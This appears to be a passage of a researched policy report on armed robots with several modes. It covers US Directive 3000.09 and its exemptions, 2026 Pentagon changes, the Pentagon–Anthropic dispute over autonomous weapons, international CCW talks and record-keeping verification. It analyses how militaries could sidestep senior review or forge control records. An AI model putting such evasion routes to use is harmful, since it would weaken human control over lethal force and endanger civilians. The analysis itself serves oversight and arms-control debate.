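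Researchers could vary the order of the missions to test whether each use of autonomous fire makes the next seem normal. Some crews would first face drones, then vehicles with people inside, and finally people on foot. Others would practise for just as long in semi-autonomous mode before facing people on foot. If the first group used autonomous fire against people more often, that would support the slippery-slope argument. If both groups switched off autonomous fire when people appeared, that would suggest soldiers can keep to a rule of letting machines attack only machines.

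The number of crews needed depends on the size of the effect. If 30% of crews without the built-in mode and 41% of crews with it used autonomous fire against people, researchers would need about 290 crews per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rates were 20% and 50%, about 36 per group would be enough. Lin-Greenberg had only seven teams of experts, so an army would probably have to run the larger experiment as part of its own training.

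Soldiers in a simulator know that nobody will die, which could make them quicker to select autonomous fire than they would be in battle. Knowing that researchers are watching could have the opposite effect. Both groups would share these distortions, so the difference between their rates of selecting autonomous fire would be more informative than either rate alone. The experiment would cover only crews and their immediate superiors, not the defence ministry that would decide whether to put an autonomous mode on the control screen and set the rules for using it.

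## United States rules on switching weapons to autonomous operation

The main US rules for adding and using an autonomous mode are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons, and they may approve any lawful weapon that meets its standards. Many people wrongly believe that it bans autonomous weapons.

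A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon also wrongly thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots. According to Lawfare, the directive only adds a review to the ordinary steps in developing a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible office in 2023, says in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim of the rewrite was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the policy.

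The false belief that autonomous weapons are forbidden may itself have been a barrier, since officers who held it would have been unlikely to propose such weapons. If so, the Pentagon made autonomous weapons slightly easier to reach in 2023 just by explaining its existing policy.

### What every weapon must allow

Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A Patriot crew may have one minute to decide, while the operator of a robot on a quiet road has much longer, so a more exact rule might suit one of them badly. However, the vague wording also makes the standard hard to break.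 Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The rules also require a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must give trained operators clear feedback and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators know what the system can do.

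These rules make a crew less likely to select autonomous fire by accident or forget that it is on. They do much less to stop a crew from selecting it deliberately. The directive requires protection against tampering and intruders, but it does not specifically require a password or other lock to restrict an authorised operator's access to the autonomous mode.

### Which weapons need senior review

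Under the 2023 version, the military must get approval for an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer. Before operational use, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The Department of Defense expressly applies this requirement to "weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". The Army therefore cannot avoid review of a multi-mode weapon by promising to use it mainly in semi-autonomous mode.

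Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to operate autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select equipment as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
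- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment.

The Patriot's automatic mode fits the second exemption, and so would a supervised Bullfrog turret that fired at drones from a crewed vehicle. The same turret would need senior review before it could select people on foot as targets, even if its software and controls stayed the same. As written, the review requirement is a fairly strong barrier to the change critics fear most, from targeting drones to targeting people.

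Exempt weapons still go through ordinary purchasing, testing and legal review, and officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt. Little is known about how the senior review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes much the same silence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon, or whether programme managers usually design weapons to fit an exemption.

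### What happens when the radio link fails

Under the 2012 version, if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, as it would when jammed, the weapon could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The robot on the road could finish attacking a truck its operator had marked, but it could not start looking for another one.

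The 2023 version does not contain that sentence, but the change is probably smaller than it looks. If the Army designed the robot to choose new targets whenever it lost its link, the robot would have a mode intended for autonomous operation. It would therefore lose the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and need senior review, unless another exemption applied. The general rule about keeping to the commander's intentions also still applies, and designers must consider jamming as a cause of failure.

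Still, an engineer could follow the old rule without working out anyone's intentions, and a tester could check it by switching off the radio. The new version leaves more to interpretation. The former official writing in War on the Rocks saw the war in Ukraine as proof that militaries need AI-enabled weapons, partly because jamming disrupts remote control. That may help explain why the new version no longer includes the sentence, but the directive gives no reason.

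### One robot's path to autonomous fire

Suppose the Army already owns the armed robot that guards a road, with only a remote-controlled and a semi-autonomous mode. Officials recorded that nobody intended it to operate autonomously, so it never went to senior review. Now each operator has to watch several robots, and the Army wants them to attack armed trucks by themselves under supervision. Under the 2023 directive, the change would go roughly as follows:

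1. *Experiments.* Engineers write the software and try it on a test range. They do not yet need senior approval, because formal development of a smaller weapon begins only after a preliminary review of its design.
2. *First review.* The Army asks for permission to develop the mode, because it would be modifying a weapon that had never been through senior review. A working group drawn from across the department supports the three officials. They have to verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the robot will keep to the intended time and area, and that the plan accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.
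3. *Testing.* Testers look for new operating states and for new ways of moving between them. They may have to repeat operational tests of the whole robot.
4. *Second review.* Before any unit gets the mode for operations, three officials check the results under realistic conditions, the training, the controls and the final legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the robot if it behaves in unintended ways.
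5. *Use.* The regional commander must keep the robot within the approved uses. Rules of engagement then determine whether an officer near the road may turn the mode on.

The testing is a bigger job than adding one item to a menu suggests. A robot with *n* modes has *n*(*n* − 1) possible changes from one mode to another, so adding a third mode raises the number from

2 × 1 = 2 to 3 × 2 = 6.

Four of the six changes are new. One of them returns the robot from supervised autonomous fire to remote control, possibly while the gun is tracking a truck. The operator needs to know whether the gun will then hold fire or finish the attack.

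The 2012 version of the directive required tests of every new operating state. Since 2023, the Pentagon's director of operational testing has decided when such tests are necessary. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. A smaller office might ask for fewer tests, although the rules don't require it to.

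If officials follow all five steps, switching the robot to autonomous fire takes far more than changing a setting, which counts against the critics' argument. But once they have approved the mode, they do not need to approve each use. An officer could turn it on every night for a year without asking Washington, as long as the targets and surroundings stayed within the terms of the approval.

Suppose the same officer then wants to move the robot to a village, or to let it attack people on foot. The Army needs a new review if the new targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from those it described the first time, but the directive does not define "substantially". The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if someone from the service or agency concerned asks. The Army therefore first judges for itself whether its change is big enough for others to examine.

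### Where the change could avoid senior review

The largest gap comes from the word "intended", because the exemption depends on how people intend to use a robot rather than on what it can do. The Army could still treat a robot as semi-autonomous if the manufacturer delivered it with software that can already select and attack trucks but left the option off the operator's menu. The directive's flow chart likewise includes the question of whether the military "only intended" the weapon for semi-autonomous use.

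Regional commanders still need approval to use or modify that robot for non-exempt autonomous attacks. But the robot would already be technically able to carry them out, and no senior official would have reviewed the software that made this possible. This is a practical concern because weapons like the Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission but wait for an operator's decision.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter just as much. The 2012 version exempted supervised autonomous fire in defence of crewed platforms and bases, but not uncrewed vehicles, and it ruled out selecting people as targets. The 2023 version added uncrewed vehicles and limited the targets to equipment. It requires attacks on crewed platforms to be sudden or massed for the exemption to apply, but sets no such condition for uncrewed vehicles.

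The robot on the road is an uncrewed vehicle and the armed pickup truck is equipment, so the Army could argue that a supervised mode for shooting at trucks that threaten the robot needs no senior review. Pentagon lawyers might reject that argument, which would be weaker for a robot guarding the road for other troops than for one protecting only itself. The limit to equipment does not protect people inside the equipment, and the four people in the truck would probably die if the robot fired on it.

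The Army might also avoid the review by describing the targets loosely. If it counts six scattered trucks as one "specific target group", a robot that hunts for them is still officially semi-autonomous.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask for a waiver. Under the 2012 rules, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate clause still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of new and modified weapons. An army under attack and short of operators would have a good claim to urgency, so the Deputy Secretary could waive the review fastest when autonomous fire is most tempting.

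Sharkey worried that engineers would make a robot autonomous first and arm it later. Directive 3000.09 only partly addresses this. It doesn't cover unarmed robots, so the Army could perfect a scout vehicle's ability to drive itself and detect people without any review under the directive. Adding a gun would make the scout a weapon and bring it under the directive, but the only work left might be connecting the gun to software that already worked.

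### Whether the directive is still in force

The 2023 directive is most likely still in force in December 2026, though an update is overdue. President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) on 5 June. The order gave the Secretary of War (its term for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated version appears to be public as of early December. The order did not cancel the directive, which has no expiry date, so the existing rules should apply until the department replaces them.

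Some uncertainty remains because the order also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. But the Pentagon published both earlier versions of the directive and would probably publish a new one.

The order could lead to either looser or stricter rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might include senior review. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor and correct them. The department must also now reconsider the directive every year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the order makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI.

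US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked the Pentagon how it would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. Gallego also warned that an accident could lead another country to stop letting American forces use its bases or airspace, and that an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon fielded too quickly. The worry about American troops is reasonable, because Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft.

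Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo on AI "apparently removed" the Pentagon's main principle, the requirement for appropriate human judgment. This is probably too strong, because the memo did not replace the directive, and Liang still described the requirement as established policy that summer. Liang more cautiously reads the memo as implying a reassessment of earlier restraints.

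### The other changes of 2026

The other changes mostly help the military buy and organise uncrewed weapons. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new office for them in a memo. Its head is the "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, a title for someone who manages a group of weapons programmes. The 2023 directive does not name this official as a reviewer, so creating the job did not by itself change who must approve autonomous fire.

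In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the military's defences against drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected copy followed in November. The aim is to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that can destroy drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

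These approvals cover getting a weapon to the troops, not letting it attack new kinds of target. That distinction matters less for drone defences than for other weapons. A supervised gun that fires at drones to protect a base is already exempt from senior review, so the ordinary purchasing process is the main check on it. If the Pentagon shortens that process, officials may spend less time on their only close examination of the gun's automatic mode. More units would also own guns that could select ground targets after a software change.

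The most ambitious of the year's changes is Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, also reports a plan to discuss the command's purchasing and other powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers as necessary, according to the memo.

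The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly. The published parts of the memo do not exempt those weapons from senior review. But the command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", and the directive already gives comparable duties to Special Operations Command, which can develop weapons and submit them for review. If the new command gained the same role, its four-star commander, whose job would be to expand autonomous warfare, could propose autonomous modes to the same reviewers.

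Money may change more than the organisation does. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 with $225 million, was the subject of a budget request of roughly $54 billion for 2027. That is

54,000 / 225 = 240

times as much. Even if Congress provided only part of it, the military could acquire many more weapons in which full autonomy was a small further step.

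### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also restrict autonomous use, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to do in 2026. In January Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was willing to change some terms but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

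The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. On 27 February Hegseth directed officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted the new terms. A legal battle with Anthropic followed. The government's concern is clearest in the June order, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

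Both sides have a reasonable point. A commander should not discover during a battle that a supplier has blocked the software, and officials, unlike companies, answer to voters. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the software makes too many mistakes, and a supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. The directive's tests are supposed to identify unreliable weapons, so the disagreement is partly about whether a supplier should rely on the Pentagon to apply those tests.

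The dispute has had little direct bearing on weapons that already have several modes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. An army wouldn't need Anthropic's or OpenAI's help to put a widely available neural network in a robot, as Russia reportedly did in its V2U drone. A supplier's refusal matters more if the weapon needs a model that few companies can build.

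### Proposals to change the rules

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon has detailed rules for developing lethal autonomous weapons but too few for using them. Deveraux shares McFarland's view that people already control such a weapon through the decisions they make beforehand, and proposes rules on four things:

- *Certification:* officers who plan or order these attacks would need special training and a recorded qualification.
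- *Authority:* a commander could approve an attack after a trained staff had completed the planning, without having to ask unnecessarily senior officers.
- *Restrictions:* units would work through a checklist that limited targets and situations according to the mission.
- *Accountability:* units would investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

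Deveraux's proposal would fill a gap in the rules for the robot on the road. The present directive requires commanders to use the robot lawfully, with care and as approved, but gives them no checklist for deciding whether traffic on a given night is light enough for autonomous fire. Training and accident reports might make officers more cautious. Moving the decision down the chain of command would have the opposite effect, because an officer with a trained staff could select the autonomous mode more quickly and more often. The proposal would therefore make autonomous fire more orderly, but probably not less frequent.

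Tan, in Just Security, argues for narrower changes to the directive rather than an overhaul. Tan says the Pentagon should specify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" and explain how the rules apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander. A strict standard for defining target groups would stop the Army from calling the robot semi-autonomous while it hunted scattered trucks, but a loose one would officially allow this, so clearer wording would not necessarily tighten control.

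Bondar and Mande go further in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They would define an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other machines to attack them. Otherwise, officials might examine a robot closely but overlook a separate computer that selects its targets. But Bondar and Mande also want the military to experiment with autonomy sooner, in its own training and exercises, because they think Russia is learning from using autonomy in combat.

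One argument for keeping the present rules is that they are flexible. The same process can handle a missile defence system, an underwater drone and the road robot, and officials can demand more of the riskier systems. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, argued that the directive needed updating but not a broad rewrite, and reported that the Pentagon and a commission appointed by Congress agreed. Another rewrite could also confuse people who had misunderstood the old rules and had just begun to learn what they meant.

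That case is good on structure, since two senior reviews with tests between them are a sensible way to add an autonomous mode to a gun. It is weaker on latent software, where a small change to the directive would help. If the first exemption depended on whether a weapon *could* select and attack targets by itself, rather than on whether anyone intended it to, officials would have to examine the autonomous mode before the Army bought the weapon. The drawback is that they would have to do more reviews, including some of weapons that the military never planned to use autonomously.

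Congress could also put the review into law through a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. According to Liang, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and return it to manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a central record of failures and near misses. These records could show investigators which mode a robot was in when it fired.

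The Senate committee largely supported autonomous weapons and wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and in July it was unclear whether the Senate's language would survive. The difference matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without a vote. If the review were law, a future defence secretary would have to persuade Congress to drop it.

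## Other militaries and the international negotiations

Britain, China, Russia and Israel have published much less than the United States about how a weapon may gain or use an autonomous mode. Most of what they have said is in general policy papers and in statements to the United Nations. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Much of the argument has been about how to define an autonomous weapon, and a robot with several modes can fit one definition but not another.

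### One robot under two definitions

Suppose the armed robot on the road has remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and supervised autonomous modes. Its operator can switch it off from the shelter and has so far used only remote control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its October 2025 position paper lists weapons already in use, such as mines and the guns that defend ships, that either fit this definition or "have modes that function in this manner". The robot has such a mode, so it seems to belong on the list even if nobody ever selects that mode. But the phrase describes existing weapons and does not settle whether rules for autonomous weapons would apply to the robot while a person is steering it.

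China, by contrast, would presumably call the robot "acceptable", a category that allows a high degree of autonomy as long as people can suspend the weapon at any time. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, no human controls them at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of the circumstances or the target, and they learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The robot has only the first feature. Its operator can switch it off, and its software looks for particular vehicles and does not learn during use.

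An enemy could make the off switch useless by jamming the radio. But China's list seems to describe how a weapon is designed, so a timer that stopped the gun after ten minutes without contact would probably keep the robot acceptable. If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five features, even the Harpy is acceptable, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. China says its list is not exhaustive, which allows a stricter reading but does not commit China to one.

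The two definitions differ partly because they have different purposes. China's covers weapons to be banned, while the ICRC's covers weapons that need rules, and the ICRC would restrict most of these rather than ban them. A government can therefore support a ban that uses China's definition and still develop sentry guns and drones that fire by themselves.

### What Britain, China, Russia and Israel say

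Britain's main statement, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. A British commander could therefore use a robot's fully autonomous mode and comply with the policy if the area, hours and targets were narrow enough.

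Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This is compatible with the Brimstone missile's fire-and-forget mode only if setting the missile's search area counts as human involvement. An older British definition was even narrower, reserving "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no weapon could do. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition it could apply in practice, but the government declined.

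China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under such a ban, an army could keep an autonomous mode ready as long as nobody switched it on. China's closest equivalent to a rule on modes is its requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. It has not published who in its armed forces may select a mode.

Russia opposes a treaty and argues that the existing laws of war are enough. Of the four countries, though, it has been the most explicit about changing modes. In papers for the UN talks, it has said that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change an autonomous weapon's mode of operation or deactivate it. The "higher-level control system" could be another computer, and Russia wants each state to decide what form human control takes. The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered without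 modems seem to fall short of even this loose standard, since nobody could have changed their mode after launch. But Russia's definition may exclude them, because it covers unmanned equipment "other than ordnance", and a drone that blows itself up on its target is arguably ordnance.

Israel has told the UN talks that human judgment will be part of any process involving these weapons, throughout their life cycle. People can exercise that judgment when they design, test or approve a weapon, so the statement does not require anyone to choose each target. In practice, people still fire Israel's border turrets, but Israel does not appear to have published a rule on who could switch them to automatic fire.

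Britain, China and Russia also have a legal duty to review new weapons, under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined the protocol. Article 36 applies to a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", which arguably includes a robot that gains an autonomous mode through an update. But each government decides for itself whether such a robot qualifies, carries out its own review and rarely publishes the result, so outsiders know even less about these approval barriers than about the American one.

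### The treaty the Red Cross wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. The treaty would limit all other autonomous weapons in what they target, how long and how widely they operate, and their use near civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

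The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed exact wording for two of these provisions. The first would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Because it applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, a Super aEgis II sentry gun with an automatic mode for shooting people would be illegal to develop, even if every buyer kept a person in control.

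The second provision would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon launched during that time might destroy the bus after it has returned to ordinary use and is full of civilians.

The robot's supervised mode would probably pass the first test but fail the second. Its software looks for a vehicle, so it may not count as targeting people, even though four people are inside. But the target is a civilian pickup truck with a removable gun. An army could still use the mode against tanks. Within the other limits, the Phalanx could still fire at missiles and the Harpy at radars. The two provisions would therefore allow most established uses of automatic fire while preventing the change that critics fear most.

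The ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Even in a place such as a mined and fenced border strip, where an army could argue that almost everyone present is an attacker, a soldier can surrender, and a gun that recognises only raised arms may miss the surrender. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, argued again for the specific ban on weapons that target people.

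### What the UN experts agreed

The CCW's expert group had a mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 its Dutch chair revised a draft that delegates called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had several provisions that matter for weapons with more than one mode:

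- *Definition:* the text covered weapons that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon did not escape just because a person had set the parameters of its targets.
- *Deactivation:* states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- *Changes during a mission:* the system should not be able to alter its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through learning in real time.
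- *Later modification:* states should review changes to existing autonomous weapons that significantly affect how they select and engage targets, or their expected effects.

None of these provisions would stop an operator from selecting the autonomous mode. The rule on mission parameters restricts only the machine. It might apply to a robot that began choosing targets when its radio failed, unless the designers could argue that people had approved this response in advance. The rule on modification covers "existing" autonomous weapons, so it would not clearly apply to a remote-controlled robot that gained its first autonomous mode. A separate provision on legal reviews of newly developed or acquired weapons would probably cover that case.

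On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report, which nearly 130 countries supported, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that is "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, and of killing people by doing so, when no operator intervenes.

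The word "capable" helps address concerns about dormant modes, because a robot that can attack by itself fits the description even if its operator has only ever used it under remote control. The main US exemption from senior review depends instead on how people intend to use a weapon. But it is unclear how far "capable" extends. Software that the manufacturer has left off the operator's menu seems to count, and an update that nobody has written surely does not, but a finished update that has not been installed is harder to classify.

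Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), sees a problem in the other half of the phrase, "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the new wording, a network of sensors, computers and launchers could be an autonomous weapon in one combination today and in another tomorrow. The chair said the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the description covers robots that receive their targets from a separate computer, but it may also include equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

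Fitting the description does not make a weapon illegal, and several of the stronger rules were dropped during the negotiations. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. By July the draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature, according to the ICRC, and it did not ban targeting people. The December draft also told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. The chair deleted the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. According to an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the reason was that some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already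 had.

The chair also called terms such as "substantially" ambiguous and replaced them with "material", which does not seem much clearer. The US directive uses "substantially" to set when a changed weapon needs a new review.

Britain told the meeting that the revised text was clearer and more concise, and South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood. Austria regretted the paragraph's deletion, and Switzerland called what remained the minimum needed to move forward. In October, the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had been removed after three years of talks. Human Rights Watch was disappointed too, but thought the text was enough to start negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

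### The November 2026 review conference

Many governments wanted to do that at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general, and 76 that would negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, which is

70 / 128 ≈ 55%

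of its members. A majority is not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus and any member can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then just an instrument. At about two in the morning, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three.

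The final decision, on 21 November, gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments will not decide whether it should be binding until it is drafted. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

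The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. The Swiss view has some merit because the group previously had to write only "elements" and now has to produce an instrument. However, the mandate does not commit governments to binding rules, and it gives Russia and the United States another chance to block them. Unless governments change the timetable, the CCW will not produce a new international rule on autonomous modes before the end of 2028.

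Løvold concludes that serious states will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is an obvious place because it votes by majority. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and by 166 to 3 in 2024. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second set up the consultations held in New York in May 2025. Russia voted against both, and the United States and Israel joined it in opposing another resolution in 2025. These resolutions are not binding and set no rules on modes. The Assembly could launch treaty negotiations, but countries that opposed them could stay out. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would not cover many of the weapons that matter most, though it might still influence what their suppliers and allies are willing to do, as the landmine ban did.

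### Why inspectors cannot see the mode

Arms inspectors usually check things they can count or measure, such as missiles, launchers or stocks of chemicals. A robot with several operating modes has the same gun, cameras, computer and radio in every mode. The difference may be a single condition in its software, which holds fire until the operator approves. An engineer can delete that condition without changing the hardware.

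Inspectors could ask to examine the software instead. An army would be reluctant to agree, because learning how the gun recognises a truck would show an enemy how to hide one from it. Even a full inspection would show only which version was installed that day, and soldiers could load another after the inspectors left.

Hardware can sometimes show that a person was not in control. A drone with no antenna or cable cannot receive an operator's commands, which is why the missing modems in the V2U were informative. But a working radio does not show that anyone used it, so an army could hide autonomous attacks simply by leaving the radios in. For the same reason, investigators could not have established the Kargu-2's mode in Libya from wreckage alone.

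### Records of human decisions

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that a treaty should require states to prove human control by keeping records. For each attack, the weapon's control system would save what the operator saw, what they did and when, and who was responsible. To protect its secrets, the state would keep the record and hand over only a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the file.

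Changing even one pixel of the video would change its hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the video from the hash. The state would deposit the hash with an international body soon after the attack. If someone later claimed that a machine had chosen to destroy a particular truck, inspectors could ask for the record of that attack, recalculate its hash and compare it with the deposited one. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the deposit.

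Inspectors could also open records at random. If 5% of a month's records were false and inspectors opened 50 of them, the chance of picking at least one false record would be about

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

They would still have to recognise that it was false.

Militaries would object that opening even one record could reveal how well a camera works at night or where an operator was sitting. A sudden increase in the number of hashes could also warn an enemy that an offensive had begun, but a state could avoid this by depositing one combined hash a day, however many attacks it made. The risk from opening records is harder to deal with. Inspectors could work in a secure room, or wait until the information was out of date, but waiting would delay any finding for months or years.

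Forgery is the more serious objection. A hash can show that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but the record may already have been false. An army could let the robot fire by itself and have the software add an operator's approval before calculating the hash. A sealed chip in the control station could make this harder, but the army would own the chip and have plenty of time to break its security. The army could also leave some robots out of the system. Inspectors would then need outside evidence of a strike, such as a burnt-out truck and a witness, to notice that a record was missing.

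The scheme would therefore do little against a state determined to cheat from the start, but it would be more useful against gradual drift. Accurate records would show how long operators took to decide, and a unit whose operators approved every target within half a second would have a control problem even if it never left semi-autonomous mode. Commanders could use such records with or without a treaty. A missing record would be awkward for a government that had promised to keep one, whereas at present nobody expects a record.

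### Banning the capability or regulating its use

A treaty could forbid weapons that are able to select and attack targets by themselves, or it could allow them and restrict when armies use them. A ban on the capability addresses the worry about built-in modes more directly, because a commander whose radios fail during a battle cannot switch on a mode the robot does not have, and engineers might need months to add one. The landmine treaty similarly forbids its members to produce and keep anti-personnel mines as well as to lay them.

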